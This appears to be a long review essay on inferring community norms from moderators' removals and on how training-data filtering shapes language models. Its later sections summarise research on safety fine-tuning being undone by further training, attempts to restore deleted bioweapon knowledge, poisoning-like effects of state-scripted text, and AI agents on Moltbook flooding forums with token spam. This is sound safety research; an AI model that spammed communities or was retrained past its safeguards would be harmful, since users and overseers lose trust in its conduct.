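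She could also ask the moderators to judge comments in a private copy of their queue. Koshy and colleagues did this with moderators from other subreddits, who applied r/ChangeMyView's rule to real comments. Nobody else has to read the test comments, and the moderators review every one, so leaving a comment up means they approved it. But moderators who know they are in a study may read more carefully than they would at the end of a long evening.

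### Displaying the rules on r/science

Researchers can also let people write their own comments and randomise whether they see the rules first. *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2016) describes an experiment run with the moderators of r/science, which then had 13.5 million subscribers and about 1,200 volunteer moderators. For 29 days, a program displayed the rules at the top of randomly chosen discussions. The moderators changed their own view of the site so that they could not tell which discussions had the message and so could not be stricter or more lenient there.

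The final analysis covers 2,190 posts about journal articles and 18,264 comments by newcomers. Displaying the rules increased the number of newcomers' comments by 70% on average, and increased the chance that a newcomer's comment complied with the rules by 8 percentage points. Matias counted a comment as compliant if moderators did not remove it.

In his first analysis, Matias (2016) estimated increases of 38.1% and 7.3 points from 2,214 posts, 24 of which were question-and-answer sessions with scientists. The message seemed to reduce newcomers' comments by 65.5% in those sessions, whereas it increased them by 59% in ordinary discussions. Without the 24 sessions, 2,190 posts remain, exactly the number in the final analysis, so leaving them out probably explains much of the change in the estimate. The opposite effect in the sessions is uncertain because there were so few of them and Matias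 had not planned the comparison. The message in the sessions was also longer and worded differently.

Although newcomers followed the rules more often, the moderators' workload grew. In the month before the experiment, moderators had removed about 52% of newcomers' comments. At that rate, if a group of discussions without the message attracted 100 newcomer comments, moderators would remove about 52. With the message, there would be 170 comments, and moderators would remove 44% of them, or about 75. In the first analysis, removals of all comments, including those by regular members, rose by 36.1% in ordinary discussions. Someone with only the removal log might conclude from this increase that behaviour had got worse or that the moderators had become stricter.

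Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups* quotes Matias as attributing the improvement to a change in "how people behaved … and who chose to join". The experiment shows that more newcomers joined in. They may have complied better because the message led the same people to write more carefully, or because it attracted more careful people. The experiment can't separate these explanations because, as Matias notes, his program recorded only people who commented.

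To separate these explanations, researchers need to know who could have commented but did not. *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment* describes a study in which researchers recruited people through advertisements on Reddit, surveyed them, and randomly assigned them to six subreddits created for the study, two of which emphasised civility. Because the researchers know who belongs to each group, they can compare members who comment with those who stay silent.

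Messages about norms do not work everywhere. Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024), in *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, showed 4,081 people a simulated social media feed, with one of seven kinds of message when they entered. Some messages described what other people do or approve of. None significantly changed how much people engaged with harmful content. The r/science message was more specific, since it listed the rules and the penalties for breaking them, and it appeared in the discussion where newcomers were about to write.

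A researcher could adapt the r/science design to test an unwritten rule she has inferred. With the moderators' permission, she could display the rule in randomly chosen discussions, again hiding from them which discussions show it. If moderators enforce the rule and newcomers had not known about it, moderators should remove a smaller share of newcomers' comments in those discussions. If nobody enforces it, newcomers might obey it anyway, but the share removed should hardly change. She would have to keep the test short, because members who repeatedly see a mistaken rule may come to treat it as real, much as the learners in Oldenburg and Tan's simulation came to share norms that served no purpose.

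## Deciding whose rules the removals express

An experiment that displays an inferred rule can show that moderators enforce it, but other members of the forum may not share it. Suppose a moderator removes a comment mocking a politician. The log entry could look the same whether members expect one another not to post such comments, the moderator just likes the politician, or the site's policy bans the comment regardless of what members think. It could also look the same if she is protecting herself because she fears that the site's administrators will close the subreddit or that members will accuse her of favouritism. *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action* (Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2022) notes that people who decide whether to punish also consider how observers will judge their motives.

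### Inferring a punisher's motives

Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, model an observer who tries to work out both how wrong an act was and what moved the authority who punished it. The observer imagines the authority choosing between doing nothing, a mild punishment and a harsh one. Leaving out two scaling constants, the value of each option p to the authority is

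U(p) = b × U_target(p) + j × U_justice(p) + s × U_self(p)

U_target is the harm to the person punished, expressed as a negative number that moves further below zero as the punishment gets more severe. U_justice is highest when the punishment is in proportion to the wrongness of the act, and falls if the punishment is too lenient or too harsh. U_self is what the authority personally gains or loses. The three weights represent the authority's motives. The weight b is positive if she wants to spare the target and negative if she wants to hurt him, j measures how much she cares about justice, and s measures how selfish she is.

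The observer expects her to choose the best option usually but not always, as in Ziebart's method for explaining people's routes. The probability of each option is proportional to exp(β × U(p)), and a larger β means more consistent choices. After seeing the choice, the observer works backwards with Bayes' rule, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

P(wrongness, b, j, s | p) ∝ P(p | wrongness, b, j, s) × P(wrongness, b, j, s)

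Wrongness affects the choice only through U_justice. If j is zero, the authority punishes harmless and harmful acts equally often, and an observer can learn nothing about wrongness from her punishments. Platform policy has no term of its own, but an observer could include it in U_self, since a moderator who ignores the site's rules may lose her position.

### The same removal by different moderators

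Suppose a newcomer thinks a forum's norms are equally likely to forbid or allow mocking a certain politician. A moderator then reads a comment that mocks the politician. The table gives invented removal probabilities for three moderators and what the newcomer should conclude from each decision.

| Moderator | Removes it if norms forbid it | Removes it if norms allow it | Chance that norms forbid it, after a removal | Chance that norms forbid it, if she leaves it up |
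|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 80% | 10% | 89% | 18% |
| Supports the politician | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Opposes the politician | 40% | 2% | 95% | 38% |

If the impartial moderator removes the comment, the chance that the group's norms forbid it rises from 50% to 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1), or 89%. A removal by a known supporter raises it only to 61%, because she would often have removed the comment anyway. A removal by an opponent is the best evidence of a norm, since she acted against her own taste. For the same reason, a supporter's decision to leave the comment up is the best evidence that the norms allow it.

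Outsiders seldom know a moderator's politics. Suppose the newcomer thinks there is a 75% chance that the moderator is impartial and a 25% chance that she supports the politician. After the removal, the newcomer should put the chance of a norm against mockery at 79% and the chance that the moderator is a supporter at 36%, having learned mostly about the norm. A long-standing member who was 95% sure that the norms allowed mockery would learn mostly about the moderator, and should put those chances at 16% and 60%.

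### Experiments on what observers learn

Radkani and colleagues tested their model on English-speaking adults in the United States, using imaginary societies so that nobody had an opinion about the acts beforehand. In one story, an authority named Paji catches Tudo "daxing" and can take away all, half or none of Tudo's jats. Participants rated the wrongness of the act and the authority's motives on seven-point scales, before and after learning what the authority did.

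In the first study, 358 people read stories with different background information about an authority and an act, then learned whether the authority punished the act. When participants knew only that the authority cared about justice, they rated the act 1.28 points more wrong after a punishment than after inaction. This difference was 0.59 points smaller when they had read that the authority did not particularly care about justice. When they had read that the act was harmless, a punishment changed their view of the act much less and made the authority seem less just. Radkani and Saxe (2023), in *What people learn from punishment*, had found a similar pattern among 100 people. Those who believed the authority was not motivated by justice were much more likely to answer that they didn't know how wrong the act was.

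The second study, with 535 people, varied whether the authority was the target's ally or competitor. As in the table, people learned more about whether the act was wrong when an ally punished the target or a competitor did nothing. The effect was clear when people knew nothing else about the authority, but only borderline when they had read that she was fair.

The third study is relevant to self-protection because it varied whether punishing would harm or benefit the authority. The 361 participants considered authorities who acted against their own interests less selfish and more just. The harm or benefit to the authority made no difference to how wrong participants thought the act was, but they had already read whether it was wrong. The study therefore can't show whether people learn less about an unfamiliar norm from a punisher who stands to gain.

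With settings fitted only to the first study, the model's predictions for the next two correlated with the average changes in belief at 0.87 for wrongness and 0.90 for bias, compared with 0.70 and 0.81 for simple regressions on the harm to the target. Correlations with averages don't show how well the model predicts any one person.

A fourth study showed that repeated punishment does not always make observers agree. Participants saw the authority harshly punish four people for daxing on four days. Those who initially thought daxing was wrong and those who initially trusted the authority ended up with similar views. But those who initially thought daxing was harmless remained two points away from those who thought it was wrong, and these two groups now also disagreed about the authority by about 1.7 points.

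All of this concerns what observers believe, and observers can be mistaken about an authority's motives. A researcher could use the equations to estimate real moderators' biases, but would need a log that shows who made each decision.

### Agreement between moderators and members

Asking members is a more direct way to find out whether they share a rule. Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView*, approached the moderators of 20 large subreddits, and only those of r/changemyview agreed to all the study's procedures. The researchers recorded 441,000 comments there over three months in 2021, along with the reports and moderators' decisions. The following spring they sent survey links to 8,376 people who had commented on the subreddit, and 798 completed the survey.

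Each respondent saw five comments, nearly all of which somebody had reported, and said what they would do as a moderator and what they thought the moderators would do. Two people judged each of the 1,876 comments. Respondents saw the subreddit's five rules for comments only after making these judgments, and then rated how much they supported them.

For four of the five rules, more than 70% of members rated their support at four or five out of five. Members agreed much less with how moderators applied the rules. The correlation between members' opinions and moderators' decisions was 0.15 for comments reported under the first rule, which says that direct replies must challenge the original poster's view. It was highest, at 0.45, for the rule on deltas, the points that people award to somebody who changes their mind.

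Members were hardly better at predicting the decisions. They expected moderators to remove 39% of the comments reported under the first rule, but moderators had removed 80%. Their predictions correlated at 0.89 with their own preferences, so they may have had little other information to use. When they judged the comments again with the rules in front of them, they found violations about as often as moderators did, but not reliably in the same comments. The rules' wording evidently leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

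Two members judging the same comment disagreed 30% of the time, so these low correlations do not mean that members have a rival rule of their own. On a small set of comments that four moderators also judged, members disagreed with one another 28% of the time and moderators 14%. But the moderators disagreed with the original decisions 26% of the time, nearly as often as the members did (30%), so some of the gap between members and moderators must come from inconsistent moderation decisions.

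The focus on reported comments also makes agreement look lower than it is across the whole forum. Each reported comment had an author who presumably thought it acceptable and at least one other person who objected. Suppose people report 5% of comments, and members and moderators agree on 70% of those and on all the rest. Overall agreement would then be 98.5%. But disputed comments show where a norm's boundary lies, so the 70% figure is more useful for inferring the norm.

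The answer also depends on whom researchers ask. Koshy and colleagues cite a survey in which 60% of Reddit users whose posts moderators had recently removed called the decision unfair. They also cite a study of Slashdot, a technology news site, where moderators who reviewed one another's decisions judged 92% of them fair. Koshy and colleagues' own respondents had fewer removed comments than the typical member, though adjusting for this and other differences hardly changed the results.

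Members support the rule that replies must challenge the poster, rating it 4.5 on average, so it is a norm in the full sense. But moderators largely decide for themselves at what point to enforce it. Someone who inferred the rule from removals would describe the moderators' practice fairly well but the members' expectations poorly. r/changemyview is also a favourable case for this kind of inference, because its moderators explain their decisions more than most.

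### Criticism of moderators

Moderators are easiest to suspect of self-protection when they remove criticism of themselves, because they benefit directly. In the audit by Park, Seering and Bernstein, moderators caught such comments far more often than misogynistic or vulgar ones, which fits this suspicion. But they may also have caught more of them because people often address criticism to the moderators, who are then more likely to see it.

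Two findings already mentioned seem to conflict. In *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance*, only one removed item in 103 mentioned moderators, yet in some of the subreddits that Kim and colleagues studied, moderators had removed nearly all the sampled comments containing "mod". The first finding is about the share of removed comments that mention moderators, and the second is about the share of comments mentioning moderators that get removed. Bayes' rule connects the two:

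P(removed | mentions) = P(mentions | removed) × P(removed) / P(mentions)

Both findings can hold even in one community. If members seldom write about moderators, the moderators can remove most of those comments, and these will still be a tiny share of all removals. The findings also come from different samples, and an average over 100 randomly chosen subreddits can hide a few that ban discussion of moderators.

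Much criticism of moderators certainly stays up long enough for an archive to copy it. *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance* classifies 1.89 million posts and comments about moderators from January 2020 to June 2021, and finds 40% negative and 9% positive. Outside news communities, the negative share rises from 26% where moderators remove at most 1% of content to 33% where they remove 2% to 3%. In news communities, the negative share is about ten points lower at the higher removal rate than at the lower one. Members there may want strict moderation, in which case removals express their wishes better. But stricter moderators may also remove more criticism before the archive copies it, which would also lower the negative share.

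### Agents that learn from public sanctions

A program that learns norms from punishments without accounting for motives can turn self-interested behaviour into a rule. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, built simulated agents that learn this way. Agents can "zap" others at close range. A zapped agent freezes for a while, and it loses points if it is zapped twice in quick succession. Whenever one agent has another in range, all agents learn whether it zapped, and they treat a zap as disapproval and the lack of one as approval. This record is much better than a forum's because it includes every case where an agent could have punished another but didn't.

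Each agent trains a classifier on the record to predict what the group disapproves of. The agent then gets a small bonus for zapping when the classifier predicts disapproval, and a penalty twice as large for zapping when the classifier doesn't. The agents therefore learn to punish what others punish and to avoid behaviour that gets them zapped.

In one game, agents eat berries of three colours, and each colour grows faster the more of it there is. Everyone gains if they all plant the same colour, but half the agents prefer red and half prefer green, and each would rather eat than plant. In the other game, apples grow only if agents concentrate on cleaning up one of two kinds of pollution. Groups with the classifier settled on one colour or one kind of pollution more often than groups without it, and earned more even after subtracting the penalties for being zapped. The gain came from whom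 they zapped, since they did not zap less overall.

Nothing ensured that the agents would choose the best rule. In some runs, they happened to plant blue berries early on and zap those who planted nothing. The classifiers learned this pattern, and the group settled on blue, which no agent preferred. Agents also zap rivals to get at food, and the classifiers count these zaps as disapproval too. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the classifiers may first learn a rule as simple as zapping anyone who might compete for a nearby berry. An outsider who treats every removal as an expression of the group's norms makes the same mistake as the classifiers.

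The researchers also had to stop training the classifiers after a fixed time. Otherwise, the group's earnings rose at first and then fell. One possible reason is that once nobody does a forbidden thing, the record contains no more examples of it, and the classifier can no longer classify it reliably. Removal logs also lack examples of violations of norms that everybody obeys.

### The value of enforcing silly rules

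*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) argues that a rule can be arbitrary and still be worth enforcing. It calls a rule important if obeying it directly benefits somebody else, and silly if it doesn't. Its example is the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, whose men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers and keep the arrows warm in smoke. On nine foraging trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine. One man makes very long arrows with bright feathers, and the others mock him and do not socialise with him. An observer who considered only what makes an arrow fly would miss rules that the group takes seriously.

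They argue that silly rules let people see whether others are still willing to punish. In their simulation, each of 100 members either always punishes violations or never does. Membership is worthwhile only if more than half are punishers, and members estimate this share by counting the punishers they meet. Silly rules add occasions for counting without replacing any important ones.

Suppose a member initially estimates that 60% of the group are punishers, with as little confidence as if she had met 1.2 punishers and 0.8 non-punishers. If she then meets a non-punisher, her estimate falls to 1.2/3, or 40%, and leaving starts to look sensible. If silly rules instead let her observe ten people in the same time, and six are punishers, her estimate stays at 7.2/12, or 60%.

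When 60% of members were punishers but everyone had become unsure of this, about three-quarters of the groups in which silly rules governed 90% of interactions survived to the end of the simulation. Groups with fewer silly rules survived less often. When only 40% were punishers, members were better off leaving, and groups with many silly rules broke up sooner. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) extends the idea to agents that learn by trial and error.

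Silly rules benefit a group only if they take little effort to enforce and members are unsure how many others will punish violations. In simulations where members already knew roughly what share of the group were punishers, silly rules made groups more likely to shrink or collapse, because enforcement took effort and members learned little from it.

A more serious objection, at least for forums, is that the simulated punishers enforce every rule alike. Real moderators catch some kinds of violation far more often than others, so a newcomer who sees them enforce one rule strictly can't assume that they enforce the rest. The simulated members also know all the rules from the start, and they learn from enforcement only how many people will punish. That doesn't help an outsider who doesn't know the rules.

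It is also hard to be sure that a rule is silly. A ban on thanks can seem silly, but it spares readers from having to scroll past them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues nevertheless argue that a machine should try to tell silly rules from important ones, because silly rules can vary between groups for no reason, and people would give them up first if obeying every rule became too burdensome. A removal log can't show which rules people would give up first, since it records a removal for formatting the same way as one for a threat. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave open whether machines should help enforce silly rules. People may lose information about one another if machines ignore these rules, but machine enforcement may make the rules harder to change and less informative about people's willingness to punish.

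### Telling a rule from a habit

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can learn arbitrary rules from sanctions. A small model joined two others in answering difficult exam questions. The two shared their reasoning with the newcomer only if its message followed a hidden rule, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because". Otherwise they replied "No response." A newcomer that could only look back at earlier rounds mostly failed to learn the rule, even when it used a leading model. Newcomers did better with an added component that edited their messages to fit the group's norms, but results varied widely between rules and models.

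The researchers then gave the established members personal quirks that nobody enforced. The newcomers copied these along with the rule, and those that followed the rule best also copied the most quirks. One component described the rule as requiring a certain symbol, a triangle, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish", but only the first of these four was compulsory. Components that compared accepted messages with rejected ones copied the quirks less, but still failed to separate them from the rule.

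Copying continued even when it hurt performance. The researchers limited messages to 200 words and added long-winded quirks, such as writing a sonnet before answering. With the strongest model, both accuracy and rule-following fell by more than half. Children, by contrast, copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside. To do better, a learner has to ask whether the group would have rejected a message without the quirk. An outsider looking at a removed comment likewise needs to ask whether the group would have rejected it.

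### Objections without removals on Moltbook

Members sometimes say what they object to, which leaves a record even if nobody removes anything. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for such objections on Moltbook, a Reddit-like network where only AI agents post. Their data cover 148,000 agents and about a million posts from the site's first month, January to February 2026. More than half the posts were "mbc-20" messages, short blocks of code for trading a token, and 356,389 of these messages appeared on a single day.

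The researchers examined 160 communities unrelated to cryptocurrency and found mbc-20 messages in 47. They then collected 886 posts that discussed the messages in ordinary language. A language model classified 305 of these posts as complaints, 217 of them direct, such as one that called the messages spam and said there were "zero actual conversations". At least one complaint appeared in 21 of the 47 affected communities (45%) and in 30 of the other 113 (27%).

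A complaint like this is more informative than most log entries because it gives a reason. But it may be only one agent's opinion, whereas a removal shows that somebody with authority acted. Feng and colleagues interpret the complaints from unaffected communities as enforcement across community boundaries. That goes too far, since an agent can complain elsewhere about its feed without confronting anyone, and the study did not measure whether the complaints changed what others posted. The agents may also have been repeating what people have long written about spam. In 17 of the affected communities, nobody posted about the messages, and an observer can't tell whether the agents there accepted them or never read them.

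## Teaching values to language models with filtered text

The agents on Moltbook run on language models, which learn to write from text that people have published elsewhere. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a program goes through billions of words and adjusts the model to predict each one from the words before it. Much of this text comes from the public web, so it contains what moderators left up and little of what they removed. The model learns from it much as the newcomer learned Stack Overflow's manners from old comments, except that developers have filtered the model's text a second time.

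### Two rounds of selection

The two selections combine as review and removal do on a forum. The chance that a passage x ends up in the training text is

P(in training text | x) = P(still online | x) × P(passes the developers' filters | x)

Volunteer moderators change the first factor only slightly. In the subreddits that Park, Seering and Bernstein audited, about 95% of macro norm violations stayed up, so a copy of the site would have included them. States can change it much more. In the randomised study of Chinese censorship, about a quarter of the submitted posts never appeared.

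Developers' filters can be cruder than either. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) audits C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which had been used to train two of the largest English language models of the time. C4 starts from a single snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Cleaning cut it from 1.4 trillion tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks) to 156 billion. Most of the filters target things like placeholder text and very short pages, but one deletes every page containing any word on a list of "bad" words. The list's original purpose was to keep those words out of a search engine's suggestions.

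That filter deleted 30 million of 395 million pages. These were less than 8% of the pages but contained 21% of the tokens, presumably because longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word. When Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages into 50 groups by vocabulary, only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were mainly sexual. Other groups dealt with medicine, law and politics. In a small sample, 22% of the deleted pages that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" contained nothing offensive or sexual.

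The filter also deleted 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. A word list cannot distinguish a slur used among friends from one used in an attack. African American English makes up 0.07% of C4's final pages, and restoring the deleted pages would raise this only to about 0.11%, so the list partly explains the low share. Either the crawl and the other filters had already missed most such pages, or the program that identified dialects, trained on tweets, often failed to recognise African American English on web pages.

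Developers still filter their training text. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated filters that remove "not safe for work" content and personal data before pretraining.

### Imitation, recognition and reasons

The drawbacks of filtering depend on whether the model is supposed to imitate permitted speech, recognise violations, or know why something is forbidden.

To imitate a community, a language model needs only text that the community accepts, such as retained posts, although it will also imitate the violations that moderators missed. Recognizing violations is harder, because a model that has seen only permitted text assigns low probability to both an insult and an odd remark about beekeeping. It needs examples of violations and, at some point, labels that identify them. It also needs explanations, because a thousand deleted thank-you comments would teach it that Stack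 Overflow deletes them, but not that they make technical answers harder to find. With that explanation, the model might also work out that "Same problem here!" is unwelcome.

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues tested conditional training, a method that labels bad text instead of deleting it. They scored each sentence of the training text with a toxicity classifier, then put one marker before good sentences and another before bad ones. The model learned to predict the markers and sentences together. To get acceptable text from the trained model, they prompted it with the good marker.

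A little probability shows what the markers add. A model trained on filtered text learns P(x | good), the probability of a sentence x among good sentences. Conditional training also teaches it P(x | bad), and the two together make recognition possible:

P(bad | x) = P(x | bad) P(bad) / (P(x | bad) P(bad) + P(x | good) P(good))

Suppose one sentence in 50 is bad, and a particular sentence is 200 times as likely among bad sentences as among good ones. The probability that it is bad is then 0.02 × 200 / (0.02 × 200 + 0.98), or about 80%. The filtered model has no P(x | bad), so it can't make this calculation.

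Korbak and colleagues trained small models, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on 3.32 billion tokens each. The average toxicity of the models' output, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011 with conditional training. Deleting the worst documents was also among the most effective methods. But in two of the three tasks, avoiding personal information and writing tidy code, deletion reduced the models' general ability more than any other method. One weakness of the study is that the same classifier labelled the training text and graded the results, so the models may partly have learned to avoid whatever that classifier scores badly.

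A developer could use moderators' decisions as labels instead, marking removed Reddit comments as bad and retained ones as good. Because moderators miss so many violations, a model imitating the comments marked as good would break macro norms almost as often as one imitating all of Reddit. The labels could still help a model recognise violations, since removed comments break these norms far more often than retained ones.

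### The case for including bad text

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that training a model on toxic text can make it easier to correct later. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 plus text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive and unrestricted discussion. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% across the versions, in steps of five percentage points.

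Their explanation concerns how a model stores concepts. A model represents a concept roughly as a direction in a space with many dimensions, but it has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions overlap. Li and colleagues measure the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

E(i) = max over j ≠ i of |v(i) · v(j)|

Here v(i) is the unit-length direction of concept i, and the dot product of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them. If the direction for toxicity nearly coincides with the direction for medical vocabulary, for example, suppressing toxicity also damages the model's medical writing. In a toy model, a rare feature became less entangled as its share of the training data grew. In Olmo-1B, simple classifiers reading the model's internal activity identified toxic statements about one percentage point more accurately on average when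 a quarter of the training text came from 4chan. More importantly for later correction, classifiers reading a few parts of the model became especially accurate.

The researchers then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. Steering shifts a model's internal activity away from the toxic direction while the model writes. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of good answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on one set of test prompts.

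| Later treatment | Trained on C4 only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Without treatment, the model that had seen 4chan was more toxic than the model that had not. After every treatment it was less toxic, though the difference was small after supervised fine-tuning. Strong steering also made it noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Weak steering did little damage, so its result is more impressive than the 2.6 from strong steering. On a second set of prompts, weak steering gave a smaller advantage, 20.1 compared with 24.8. Among steered models, toxicity rose again when 4chan made up more than 10% of the training text.

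The 4chan posts had no labels during pretraining. The labels came later, from people's ratings of other statements and from the preference pairs. A model can therefore get labels after it sees the examples, as long as it has seen enough examples to make use of the labels. It is less certain that the toxicity itself helped. C4 contains little slang, and the main experiments don't test adding an equal amount of harmless forum chat instead, so some of the benefit may come from showing the model how people talk online.

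Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, changed how a model encounters harmful material in training. They used programs to score web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5. A language model then rewrote pages with moderate scores to explain the danger or the history. A page selling a postcard of a 1920 lynching, for example, became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The language model turned the worst pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and says why. It then rewrote those dialogues as short essays on the ethics involved.

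They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures, taught them all to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and then trained them a little further on school mathematics. The mathematics matters because further training on harmless material can undo a model's earlier safety training. Before it, all the models refused nearly every harmful request. Afterwards they complied at these rates:

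| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% |
| Moral essays added | 20.0% |

The rate fell further, to about 8%, when the researchers scattered a warning token through harmful passages during pretraining. As the model generates text, a search procedure can then drop the continuations most likely to lead to the token. When they introduced the token only in later training, the rate was about 30%.

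The essays produced the smallest gain of the three steps, at 5.1 points, compared with 8.5 for the refusals and 10.2 for the rewritten pages, although Maini and colleagues call it the largest. They suggest that the essays teach a model why content is harmful, but a lower rate of compliance doesn't show that the model knows any reasons, because it could have learned to refuse whatever sounds dangerous. A test with 300 harmless requests on sensitive subjects is more informative, because a model that reacted only to alarming words would refuse many of them. The safety-trained model did no worse on this test than the ordinary one, although the paper's introduction mentions a modest increase in needless refusals. Even if the model did learn reasons, they came from a language model's rewriting and may differ from those of any actual community.

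### The case for deletion

The evidence for deleting training text is strongest when the aim is to keep a model ignorant of something. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to stop openly downloadable models from learning facts that could help someone make a biological weapon. Refusal training protects such models poorly because anyone who has the model can train it further, and a few hundred steps are usually enough to undo the protection.

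The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter deleted every document that contained at least two terms from a list of specialised biological vocabulary, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In a gentler version, a classifier checked the suspicious documents in the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about dangerous biology when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. Their knowledge of other subjects did not noticeably decline.

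O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, in up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models still resisted relearning it, though this was more than ten times as much retraining as the best earlier safeguards had withstood. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous facts they were given. They did well on a set of 1,000 questions that came with a passage containing the answer.

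In this experiment, the strict filter removed a good deal of harmless biology, with little effect on the models' test scores. C4's word list also deleted too much, removing two-fifths of the already scarce pages in one dialect. A score averaged over mostly standard English would hardly reflect that loss either.

### Knowledge and willingness

These results conflict less than they appear to, because O'Brien and colleagues wanted a model to lack an ability, while the other two groups wanted it to have the ability but decline to use it. To reconcile the findings, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that deletion works for precise knowledge, which comes from a few documents, and fails for general tendencies such as rudeness or a readiness to comply. A model can build an insult from ordinary words, but it can't work out the details of a laboratory procedure that way. O'Brien and colleagues also tested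 models from *Safety Pretraining* and found that filtering did not consistently make them harder to corrupt by further training.

Korbak and colleagues found that filtering made models considerably more resistant to prompts designed to provoke toxic text, but Maini and colleagues found that training on only the safest pages made a model slightly less safe than no filtering. The two studies' tests required different abilities. A model can avoid writing insults without recognising them, but it can't refuse a harmful request unless it notices that the request is harmful. The second result, a difference of five points between two training runs, could also be partly chance.

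Norms against insults appear all over the web, so a model will learn them even if developers delete many of the examples. But a norm such as r/askscience's ban on theories remembered from high school appears in few documents. As with the specialised biology, deleting those documents could leave a model ignorant of it. This would fit PluRule's finding that models do better on universal rules than on local ones, though nobody has tested whether filtering is the cause.

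### Text that a state has filtered

A government can remove one side of an argument from the text of a whole language. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) compared programs trained on Chinese-language Wikipedia and its domestic counterpart, Baidu Baike. China has blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia since 2015. Baidu Baike, which was about 16 times as large in 2019, reviews every edit before publication. Attempts to create a Baidu Baike entry on the June 1989 crackdown produced an error message.

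The study used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts have similar lists. Yang and Roberts measured how much closer political terms lay to words such as "stability" and "prosperity" than to words such as "chaos" and "decline". They report differences in standard deviations, where 0.8 counts as large. Terms for democracy scored 0.50 lower in the Baidu version than in the Wikipedia version, and terms for collective action scored 0.66 lower, while terms for the Communist Party scored 1.05 higher. With a general list of positive and negative words, the gap for collective action almost disappeared, but the gap for democracy remained. The Baidu text evidently associates protest with disorder in particular, as official propaganda does.

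The results for dissidents were inconsistent. In the Baidu version their names were closer to "chaos" and "decline", but by the general list they seemed, if anything, more positive than in the Wikipedia version. Yang and Roberts think Baidu's encyclopedia says too little about them. Two-thirds of the 18 dissidents had more links from Wikipedia pages than from Baidu pages, although Wikipedia is much smaller. A model can hardly learn to disapprove of someone its training text never mentions, and users who ask about that person may not realise that anything is missing.

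Next, Yang and Roberts used both sets of embeddings to classify news headlines as positive or negative, with identical training labels. The best classifier was right 82.8% of the time with the Baidu embeddings and 81.6% with those from Wikipedia. Comparing accuracy alone would have missed that the Baidu version tended to rate headlines about freedom and collective action more negatively. In one example, a simpler classifier with Baidu embeddings rated as negative a headline in which Taiwan's president hoped that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy too. Yang and Roberts warn that they can't isolate the effect of censorship, because it also influences who becomes an editor and what editors know.

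Developers train language models on the same sources as word embeddings, which are older and simpler. *YuLan* (2024) describes an open language model whose pretraining text includes Baidu's encyclopedia. States also add text of their own. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training collection, for articles that the Chinese government had scripted or selected. They found matching passages in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24% depending on the term.

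Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model by giving Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, extra pretraining on different sets of Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Unscripted articles from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates had a weaker effect, as did random Chinese web pages. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the model trained on random pages answered yes, while the one trained on scripted articles answered no and used the phrase "people's democracy".

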